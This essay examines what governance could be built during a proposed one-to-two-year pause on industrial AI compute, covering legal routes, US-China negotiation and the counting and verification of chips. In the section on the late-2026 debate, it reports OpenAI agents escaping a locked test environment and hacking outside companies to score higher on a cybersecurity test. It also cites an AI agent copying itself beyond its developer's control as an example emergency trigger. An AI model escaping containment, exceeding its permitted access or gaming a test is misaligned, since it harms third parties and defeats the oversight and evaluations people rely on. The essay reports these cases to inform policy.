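# What governance could be built during a one-to-two-year pause on AI compute

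## The proposed pause and how build time is measured

A compute pause would cut the industrial computing power available for artificial intelligence worldwide by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. No government has ordered one. Its advocates want it as an emergency measure in case AI systems become dangerous faster than people can learn to control them. The pause would give governments time to set up rules, inspections and institutions that do not exist yet. Its value depends largely on how many of these they could get working before it ended.

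### What a pause would switch off

"Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations and a good chip performs 4 × 10^14 a second. One chip would need about 8,000 years to finish, while a hundred thousand would need about a month. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into large buildings with fast cabling, cooling and a large power supply. Running a finished model takes far less computation per answer, but with enough users it fills data centres too. Research, training and everyday use all depend on large amounts of compute from one very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith (2026) sees as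 a source of leverage in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

The cut applies to industrial hardware. Laptops, phones and games consoles would keep working, and so would the small AI models already downloaded to them. Researchers could still devise better training methods, though they would have fewer chips to test them on. Everyday services, such as chatbots or hospital image readers, are a harder case because they may run on the same kind of chip as frontier training (the training of models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached). Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that works on extinction risk from AI, drafted an international agreement that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research while keeping current, safe applications available (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A cut of 90 percent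 or more would leave much less compute for those applications, and someone would have to decide which services got it.

A 90 percent cut would also leave ten times as many chips running as a 99 percent cut. If the world had ten million industrial AI chips, the first would leave a million and the second 100,000. In the example above, even 100,000 chips are enough for one large training run a month, so the percentage alone does not stop frontier training. Somebody also has to control what the remaining chips do. This gets harder with time because, as Carlsmith points out, any compute that escapes the restraint becomes more potent as training methods improve. If methods doubled in efficiency during the pause, a remaining tenth of the chips could do as much training as a fifth could have done before it.

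### Buterin's proposal

The figures come from Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was answering critics who thought that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, another three years after that. They argued that on this timetable, speeding up defensive technology is not enough and governments must also slow dangerous technology. Buterin first proposed legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop harmful AI, and offered the compute pause in case liability proved too weak. Even then, he wanted only the ability to pause at a critical moment, which he expected would do developers little harm.

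Buterin describes two ways to implement the pause. In the simpler one, owners register their AI hardware and authorities verify its location. In the more elaborate one, manufacturers build a trusted chip into new industrial AI hardware, which then runs only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies must have no military ties. The signatures are the same for every device, so nobody can keep one data centre running without keeping them all running. This matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them.

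He chose hardware because rules based on other measures become outdated quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model comparable in quality to the leading models for about $6 million.

Buterin does not spell out some consequences of the signature scheme. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could stop the world's AI by withholding its own, and restarting it would require all three to agree. The bodies would also have to be operating before the first such chip went into service. The lock would spread slowly because only new hardware would have it. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and every new chip carried the lock, locked chips would reach 90 percent of the stock after 3.3 years and 99 percent after 6.6. Faster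 growth would shorten these times, but nobody could get the lock into most chips quickly enough for an emergency. A pause in the next year or two would have to rely on registers of chips, knowledge of their locations and orders to shut them down.

Buterin's case for the pause rests on his claim that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no evidence for the ratio and probably did not intend it as a measurement. Taken literally, it would shrink a ten-year treaty process to about five weeks. To fit a ten-year job into a two-year pause, governments would only have to work five times as fast as usual, so the pause would be long enough even if Buterin's ratio were twenty times too high. The following sections test whether governments could work that fast, taking one governance mechanism at a time.

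He calls the pause a temporary stopgap because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

### What has to exist before the pause starts

A pause cannot begin until somebody can find most of the world's industrial AI chips and turn them off. This requires at least a rough list of the large data centres, the legal power to order their owners to shut down, some physical means of shutting them down, and enough agreement between the United States and China that neither leaves its own chips running. Carlsmith calls this sort of preparation "building the brakes" and finds the case for having the option to pause especially strong, whether or not one thinks it should be used now.

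The rest can be built during the pause: an exact count of chips, trained inspectors, devices that show what a chip is doing, licences for the compute that stays on, safety standards for restarting, and a permanent international body. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be harder to organise between states, because joint safety evaluations may force them to share algorithms and other secrets. He also warns that leaving approvals until after the halt is risky, because they become urgent quite quickly if some AI development continues despite it.

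Governments already have some power to switch AI off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, recounts the episode in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. The order involved one government and one company, and it switched off models rather than chips. Amir doubts that anything similar could work between rivals. He argues that Washington would not accept a freeze it could not confirm in Beijing, that Beijing would not stop while American firms held a lead, and that nobody can inspect an AI model the way inspectors examine a reactor. The last point is a good one about algorithms and talent, which leave little trace, but it is weaker against a cut in compute,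 because inspectors would be looking for large buildings full of chips. The distrust between the two governments remains either way, and it affects whether a pause can hold.

Unprepared governments might still act. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, predicts that if politicians become alarmed and have no sophisticated method ready, they will use a blunt one, such as closing a lab or two, banning new models, or calling in the chief executives and forbidding them to let AI improve itself. A compute pause that began this way could start sooner than a planned one, but governments would spend the first months locating the chips.

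### Where the debate stands in late 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could adapt.

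A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement whose signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A day after publication, Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed it. The signers wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause.

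The company leaders have since gone further, though none of them has called for a compute pause. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that firms in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors.

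At the end of that month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty.

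Lifland (2026) thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate hard with China. In his group's model, Amodei's waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, with wide uncertainty. He also believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If he is right, a pause of one or two years would only be the start of that slowdown, and whatever governments build during it would have to keep working long afterwards.

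Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, spent on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger. He used to share the standing objection to any pause, that time alone achieves little. When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, he writes, the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Leicht still thinks it would be a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position.

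Amodei's answer fits a slowdown better than a compute pause, because experiments on current models need chips and a 99 percent cut would switch most chips off. Drafting laws, training inspectors and negotiating treaties need very few chips, so governance is the most natural use of a compute pause. Forethought, a research organisation, suggested, for example, that the United States commit in advance to a one-month pause once AI progress crosses an agreed threshold, and spend the month at a convention drafting treaties with other countries that had verifiably paused too.

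### Starting and stopping the clock

Judging what fits into a pause requires knowing how long comparable measures took to build, and the answer depends heavily on the start and end points chosen. Build time here means the time from the political decision to create a measure until it works, which can mean either first operation or full coverage. First operation is the day a measure first does its job anywhere, such as the day of the first inspection or licence decision. Full coverage is the day it reaches every site, company or state it is meant to reach.

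In a hypothetical example, a scientist proposes an inspectorate in January 2001. Governments decide to create it in January 2007 and sign the agreement a year later. Inspectors visit their first site in July 2008 and reach the last one in July 2010.

| Clock starts at | Time to first operation | Time to full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 7.5 years | 9.5 years |
| Political decision | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
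| Signature | 6 months | 2.5 years |

The inspectorate took anywhere from six months to nine and a half years to build, depending on the start and end points used. For a pause, the fairest starting point is the political decision. Governments willing to switch off most of the world's AI chips would presumably no longer be ignoring proposals, but they would still have to negotiate, and counting from the signature leaves that time out. If they made the decision on the day a two-year pause began and built at the inspectorate's pace, the first inspection would take place six months before the pause ended, and full coverage would come eighteen months after it ended. They could close that gap by deciding eighteen months before the pause.

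When a measure should count as built depends on the measure. A licensing office is useful from its first decision. A count of chips that misses a third of them may be of little use, because a cheat would train a model on the uncounted chips.

### Two cautions about precedents

A list of how long international organisations took to set up includes only the ones that succeeded, so its average will look encouraging even if most attempts failed. The International Trade Organization, for example, would be missing from such a list. More than fifty states signed its charter in Havana in 1948, but the US Congress never approved it and the organisation never opened. A precedent can therefore show how quickly governments managed something once, but not how likely they are to manage it again.

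Fast cases often rested on years of earlier work. The World Trade Organization opened in January 1995, less than nine months after governments signed the agreement that created it. But governments had already spent more than seven years negotiating, and almost half a century working under the provisional trade agreement that stood in for the failed organisation of 1948. Forethought similarly observes that most of the drafting of a constitution often happens well before the convention meets.

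For AI, some of that earlier work has begun. Scher and colleagues have a draft agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compiled the list of domestic measures in *How to pace the US frontier* in "the better part of a week" and hoped to have the measures better tested within months. Each year of such drafting before a pause would shorten the build times during it, so measuring only from the day the chips were switched off would make governments look faster than they were.

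## Getting legal authority and a deal between rival states

The legal routes to a compute pause range from an order that one official can sign in an afternoon to a treaty that must wait for parliaments to approve it.

### Orders at home

Domestic action is usually the quickest route because it needs no foreign consent. In October 1942 the US War Production Board ordered the country's nonessential gold mines to close so that miners would move to copper and other war metals. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore. The closure lasted until the summer of 1945, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the owners no compensation. A domestic compute pause would similarly leave equipment idle and owners waiting for permission to restart.

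The board could do this because Congress had already given the president wartime control over scarce materials. Ten years later, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills without such a law, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. A president who ordered a compute pause under current law might also lose in court. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Export controls cover chips, software and know-how that go to foreigners, and the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic in June 2026. Neither power clearly allows the government to make an American company switch off its own chips when they serve American customers. Bills before Congress would create clearer powers over dangerous models, but none has passed.

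Chinese leaders have less to fear from courts. In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, which also runs on warehouses full of specialised chips. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44 percent that month to zero in July. By September their estimate was back up to about a fifth, apparently because many miners had kept operating in secret. A state has far more to gain from a secret lead in AI than those miners had from Bitcoin.

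### A political agreement

Leaders can also make promises to each other without turning them into law, so courts can't enforce them. Only the governments have to consent, and each carries out its part with the powers it already has at home.

The interim nuclear deal with Iran worked this way. Iran and six powers (the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany) agreed on it in Geneva on 24 November 2013 and began carrying it out on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, diluted or converted its more highly enriched stock, and let international inspectors into its two enrichment plants every day. In return it got sanctions relief worth about $7 billion, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen money. The powers released that money in instalments so that Iran could not collect it all and then abandon the deal.

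The interim nuclear deal with Iran was meant to last six months, but negotiators kept extending it until the full agreement took effect in January 2016. It therefore held for two years, as long as the longest compute pause under discussion. Negotiators reached it quickly, partly because American officials had been meeting Iranians in secret since 2012, and partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had inspectors in Iran, whereas no such inspectors exist for AI chips.

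Any party can undo a political agreement by changing its mind. The full agreement with Iran was also a political commitment, and President Trump left it in May 2018 even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

### A Security Council resolution

The UN Security Council can bind every member state if it finds a threat to international peace. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto it.

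On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373 in a meeting that lasted about five minutes. The resolution immediately obliged every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets, and it gave states 90 days to report on what they had done. Carrying it out was slower because each state had to pass and enforce its own laws. The last states sent their first reports in 2003, and the Council's counter-terrorism staff did not begin visiting countries until 2005.

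The UN Security Council could not impose a compute pause on the United States or China, because either would veto it. A resolution would be more useful once the two had agreed to a pause, because it could bind other countries that have data centres or might attract companies trying to keep their chips running.

The veto also affects how a resolution ends. If the resolution has no end date, any permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing the vote to lift it. If it expires after a year, any permanent member can end the pause by vetoing the renewal. A government that expects its rival to quit early will want no end date, while one that fears losing its AI industry for good will want an expiry date.

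### Treaties, provisional and ratified

A treaty normally binds a state once it has entered into force and the state has ratified it. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, which usually means support from both parties. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature decides whether to ratify. States can avoid waiting for ratification and entry into force by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally from the day they sign it or soon after.

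Governments began negotiating the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the provisional trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, in Geneva in April 1947 and signed it on 30 October. The United States and several others applied it from 1 January 1948. Much of the agreement bound them only as far as their existing laws allowed, and any of them could leave with 60 days' notice. A compute treaty applied on the same terms would be limited by the weakness of American law, because a president could promise to close data centres only if Congress had already provided the power to do so.

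The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 went through full ratification. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since October 1958 but disagreed over inspections. Distant instruments could not reliably tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites, while the Soviets would accept at most three. In July 1963 the negotiators dropped underground tests from the ban and covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from afar. They finished the text in ten days and signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October. A party can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

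| Route | Precedent | Groundwork | Final push to agreement | Agreement to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order at home | Closure of US gold mines, 1942 | Wartime powers from Congress | A single order | 7 days |
| Political agreement | Interim deal with Iran, 2013 | Secret talks since 2012 | 40 days of formal talks | 57 days |
| Security Council resolution | Resolution 1373, 2001 | A 1999 convention on terrorist financing | 17 days after the attacks | Same day |
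| Treaty applied provisionally | General trade agreement, 1947 | US proposals from 1945 | 203 days | 63 days |
| Ratified treaty | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nearly five years of failed talks | 21 days | 66 days |

The final push took 87 days for the test ban, a ratified treaty, and 97 days for the political agreement with Iran, so legal form explains less about speed than one might expect. But the test ban needed only three ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 and entered into force more than four years after governments first signed it. All five precedents would fit inside a one-year pause if the groundwork were done beforehand. If the groundwork had to be done during the pause, even two years would be too short for the test ban.

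### What to draft in advance

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, looked at what followed earlier crises, including the 2008 financial crash, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that crises seldom produce new governance mechanisms and more often bring existing ones into use. Resolution 1373 fits this pattern well, since much of its section on money came from the 1999 convention, which only four states had ratified by the time of the attacks. The partial test ban also fits, since the Americans and the British had proposed a draft in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis.

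The institute therefore recommends that diplomats draft agreements before they are needed. The scope, main obligations and compliance rules should already be settled, in language that the states have accepted. The rest should be modular, so that governments can choose the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later. Existing bodies should handle enforcement. As an example of advance drafting, Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A US-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. The amendment still did not enter into force until January 2019, because drafting in advance shortens negotiation but does not speed up ratification.

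A draft agreement for a compute pause, prepared in advance, would need to define the chips it covers, set the size of the cut, list exempt uses such as hospitals, and include a timetable for switching chips off and a form for states to declare what they have. Chatham House thinks states can leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until later, because postponing them makes it easier to start drafting. That may be right for most AI agreements, but in a compute pause, the size of each side's cut and the access for foreign inspectors are most of the bargain. If the draft left them out, states would have to negotiate the hardest part during the emergency.

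At home, the institute wants emergency powers that take effect automatically under a predefined condition. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict their operations and alert other governments, subject to the courts and strict transparency rules. This would deal with the steel mill problem if the legislature chose a measurable trigger. An investigator might be able to establish in a few days that "an AI agent has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control", whereas a trigger such as "an AI system has become dangerous" would invite months of litigation.

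Chatham House expects binding global measures against crises that escalate through autonomous systems to be decades away at best. It also warns that whether a prepared draft is used will depend on political will at the time.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed slowing AI down, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet often, and the subject comes up. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

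The September meeting produced the most on AI. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later the White House announced that both countries had agreed to create a channel for these alerts, along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI that would next meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

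By 17 November this was still unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had given a date for the next round of the dialogue or explained who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Seven weeks is not very long, given that Washington and Moscow took ten weeks to get their hotline working after agreeing on it on 20 June 1963. But a compute pause would require much more than a telephone line, and Washington and Beijing had agreed on the principle in five days and then slowed down over the details.

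Bessent wants the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human control over important decisions, but China's public summary did not include those items. On 20 November, he announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not explain how either side would check this. A promise about who makes a decision is easy to make and very hard to verify. Shutting data centres would be a much greater sacrifice, but outsiders could check at least part of it, because it is hard to fake a large building's drop in power use.

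Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements" which need careful management, but that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi sounded more cautious, urging the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he was not offering to slow AI development, since at the same summit he called AI an engine of growth and encouraged its wider use in industry.

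Neither Washington nor Beijing has published terms for a pause, so what either would accept is partly guesswork. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so Washington would probably want to keep that lead through any pause. Equal percentage cuts would preserve it. If the United States had five times as much compute as China, it would still have five times as much after both cut 90 percent. Beijing might therefore refuse equal percentages and ask for equal ceilings, or for access to better chips after the pause. More of the chips it can already buy would not tempt it much. Bessent told reporters that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced model they may buy under licence, as they try to build their own.

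American policy on chips is also moving away from concessions. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say these restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington threaten the recent improvement in relations. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

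### Whether shared danger would be enough

Frightened governments might move fast. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the test ban nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, having failed for years before it. Fear of catastrophe had already put AI at the top of the agenda for September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

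Fear might matter more than goodwill in getting rival states to pause. Suppose a government assigns a value of 10 to a pause that both sides keep, 0 to stopping alone, 6 to racing while the other side stops, and 3 to a race between both. If it thinks the other side will comply with probability *p*, stopping is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so stopping is better when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Now suppose an accident convinces the government that racing is much more dangerous than it had thought, but doesn't change its trust in its rival. If the values of 6 and 3 fall to 3 and 1, stopping is better when *p* is above 1/8, so the government needs much less trust to stop.

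The same calculation can also rule out a deal. If a government values winning the race alone at 12, more than a pause that both sides keep, it will race whatever the other side does, and no inspection regime can change that. So a deal depends on both leaders believing that an AI beyond human control would hurt them whoever built it. Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology is "almost completely good", which suggests that he does not yet believe this.

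Rival states also have a strong precedent for distrusting each other during a pause. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated, with no treaty and no inspectors. The pause lasted almost three years, which is longer than a compute pause would need. But on 30 August 1961, after preparing in secret, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later.

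The kind of crisis also matters. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, thinks that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and damaged Chinese banks, both governments might become more afraid of AI, or Beijing might only become more afraid of the United States. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to talk regularly before a crisis. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, would start by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

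Rival states would need to trust each other less if they switched off their compute in steps, much as the powers paid Iran in instalments. If both sides halved their running compute every month, they would have cut it by 94 percent after four months. If one side caught the other skipping a step, it could stop there and be only one halving behind. This would take four months of the pause, and it would work only if each side could check the other's chips every month.

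In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees room for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. That seems right for the politics of late 2026, but after a serious accident Trump and Xi could plausibly reach a political agreement quickly, perhaps within weeks. It would probably be short and vague about how to verify compliance, and either leader could drop it.

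### What one side can start alone

Each country could do much of the preparation alone. The United States could pass an emergency law with a clear trigger, make owners register their chips, rehearse a shutdown at a few data centres and decide who gets compensation. China could do the same. These steps would be worth taking even if the other side did nothing, because a government may need to stop one of its own companies. They would also make a later deal more credible, since a president who lacks the power to close a data centre has little to offer in exchange for Chinese closures.

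A country that is ahead could make part of the cut alone. With five times its rival's compute, it could switch off 80 percent and still be level. Any further cut would put it behind, and it would need to know the rival's count fairly well to know where to stop. Cuts of 90 to 99 percent that last a year or more therefore make sense only if both sides act. The same is true of exchanging chip lists and admitting foreign inspectors, because neither government would open its most valuable buildings to a rival that kept its own closed. Lifland, who wants the United States to pause first and negotiate afterwards, is in effect betting that China would follow before the United States lost its lead.

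A conditional offer falls in between. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and eight weeks later the three governments signed the test ban. Kennedy gave up little, because the Americans had finished a large series of tests the previous autumn. A president who switched off the data centres of some of the world's most valuable companies would give up much more. To limit the loss, the order could lapse after, say, 60 days unless China had begun a matching cut that American officials could confirm.

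## Counting AI chips and checking that the count is complete

A compute pause depends on a count of chips that is both correct and complete. The count is correct if the declared chips are where their owners say they are, and complete if there are no other chips. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites, but those visits can't establish completeness, because undeclared chips could be in any other building.

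Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips by hand as soon as governments let them into data centres. Chips that report their own location would take at least two years to develop because they need more secure hardware. A pause that began soon would therefore depend on manual counts.

### The makers' records

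The count would start with the chip makers because there are few of them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Each designer would hand over a list of the chips it had shipped, with the model, serial number, date and buyer. The lists would not have to go back far, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of the stock.

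Public estimates are much too rough to check whether a count of AI chips is complete. Epoch AI estimates sales from company revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and most of its figures could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If an estimate of 20 million chips were that uncertain, the true number could be between 13 million and 30 million.

A maker could also leave chips off its list, so inspectors would compare the list with the materials that went into production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three of these: advanced silicon wafers, the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and the memory itself. If a designer bought enough memory for 1.1 million chips and listed one million, it would have to show what happened to the rest, some of which would be in a warehouse and some in faulty chips.

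This check works best when the parties can see inside the same supply chain, so China's own production will be harder to verify. Huawei expected to ship around 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. If Huawei left a tenth of them off its list, the count would miss 150,000 chips, and American officials could find them only with access to Chinese factories.

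### The owners' declarations

Next, everyone who owns AI chips declares where the chips are. The companies that run the data centres should declare them too, because the user of a chip is often neither its owner nor its host. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

Most of the world's AI compute could be counted quickly because a few companies own it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent at the end of 2025. The United States has received 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to customs-based figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Even a perfect count in both countries would miss almost a fifth of the total, so a deal between them would need other countries' help from the start.

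The paperwork for tracking chips is ordinary. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and owners to get permission before reselling chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this to the American rules for factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines. The comparison works well for companies that mostly obey the law, but it is little help in judging a government that wants to hide chips, which, unlike a pharmacy, could use an intelligence service to do so. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of owners and locations could be ready in less than a year.

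### Matching the two lists

Officials then compare the makers' list with the owners' list by serial number. Many chips will appear only on the makers' list, usually for innocent reasons. Makers often record a sale when they deliver chips to a company that assembles servers, and installing the finished servers can take weeks or months. If the stock doubles every nine months and a chip takes three months to get from sale to operation, about a fifth of all chips sold are still in crates, warehouses or unfinished data halls. Assemblers, shippers and warehouse operators would therefore have to file declarations too. Other chips will have broken, and their owners may have kept no proof that they threw them away.

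Some gaps look worse. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Comparing the two counts does not show why they differ, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which quotes these figures from Bloomberg's reporting, allows that none of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China.

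Trade records can be matched in the same way. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A state that planned to cheat would presumably alter its own customs records, but it couldn't alter its trading partners' records.

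Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and analysts use it as a unit of computing power.) The central estimate is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, so when the count began, the makers' records would have the wrong location for a lot of compute.

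Chinese owners could put many of these chips back on the list by declaring them. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so the owners have little to fear from their own government. They may worry more that a declaration would help American prosecutors find their suppliers. If the United States promised not to use the declarations in court, owners would probably declare more chips than another year of investigation would find.

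### Baseline inspection

A baseline inspection checks the declarations against what is in the buildings. Inspectors can do this by checking a random sample of serial numbers. Suppose an owner has declared 50,000 chips in a building and 1 percent of them are not there. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. A building with twice as many chips would need a sample of almost the same size. A small team of trained inspectors could therefore check a very large site in days, though getting enough trained people is a separate problem.

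A pause would make chip counts easier to check in one respect, because inspectors could open servers that were already switched off without interrupting a service and losing the operator customers.

Inspectors cannot use the same method to check that the count is complete, because they can only sample from the list they have, and a secret building is not on it.

### Keeping the count up to date

Once inspectors have counted the chips, they have to make sure that nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras pointed at the chips, seals that show tampering, and joint monitoring of the doors that equipment passes through. Monitoring doors has a good precedent. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors each lived beside one of the other country's missile plants and checked what came out of the gate.

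A seal on the rack and a meter on the power supply would be most of what inspectors need to monitor chips that a pause has switched off. Owners would give notice before moving chips, and inspectors would seal the crates before shipment and open them on arrival. Without a rule for broken chips, falsely reporting a chip as broken would become the easiest way to get it off the register, so inspectors could require owners to hand over the remains.

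The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a research institute in Washington, proposed some of this for export control. It wants companies to notify the US government whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. It also wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China.

Such location checks rely on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within four milliseconds cannot be more than 600 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. If someone extracts the key, another machine can reply while the real chip is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined state. Software may therefore catch ordinary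 smugglers, but it would not be enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Engineers could instead put a secure processor next to each existing chip and seal both in a tamper-proof box. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. Someone would also have to find each chip before fitting the box.

| Measure | Scher and Thiergart's estimate of the time needed |
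|---|---|
| Registry of owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Inspections that check identity and number | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of doors and perimeters | Under 2 years |
| Seals and other tamper-evident protection | 1–5 years |
| Location checks by timed signals | 2–4 years |

These are rough judgements about technical readiness, and they assume that governments badly want the measures to work.

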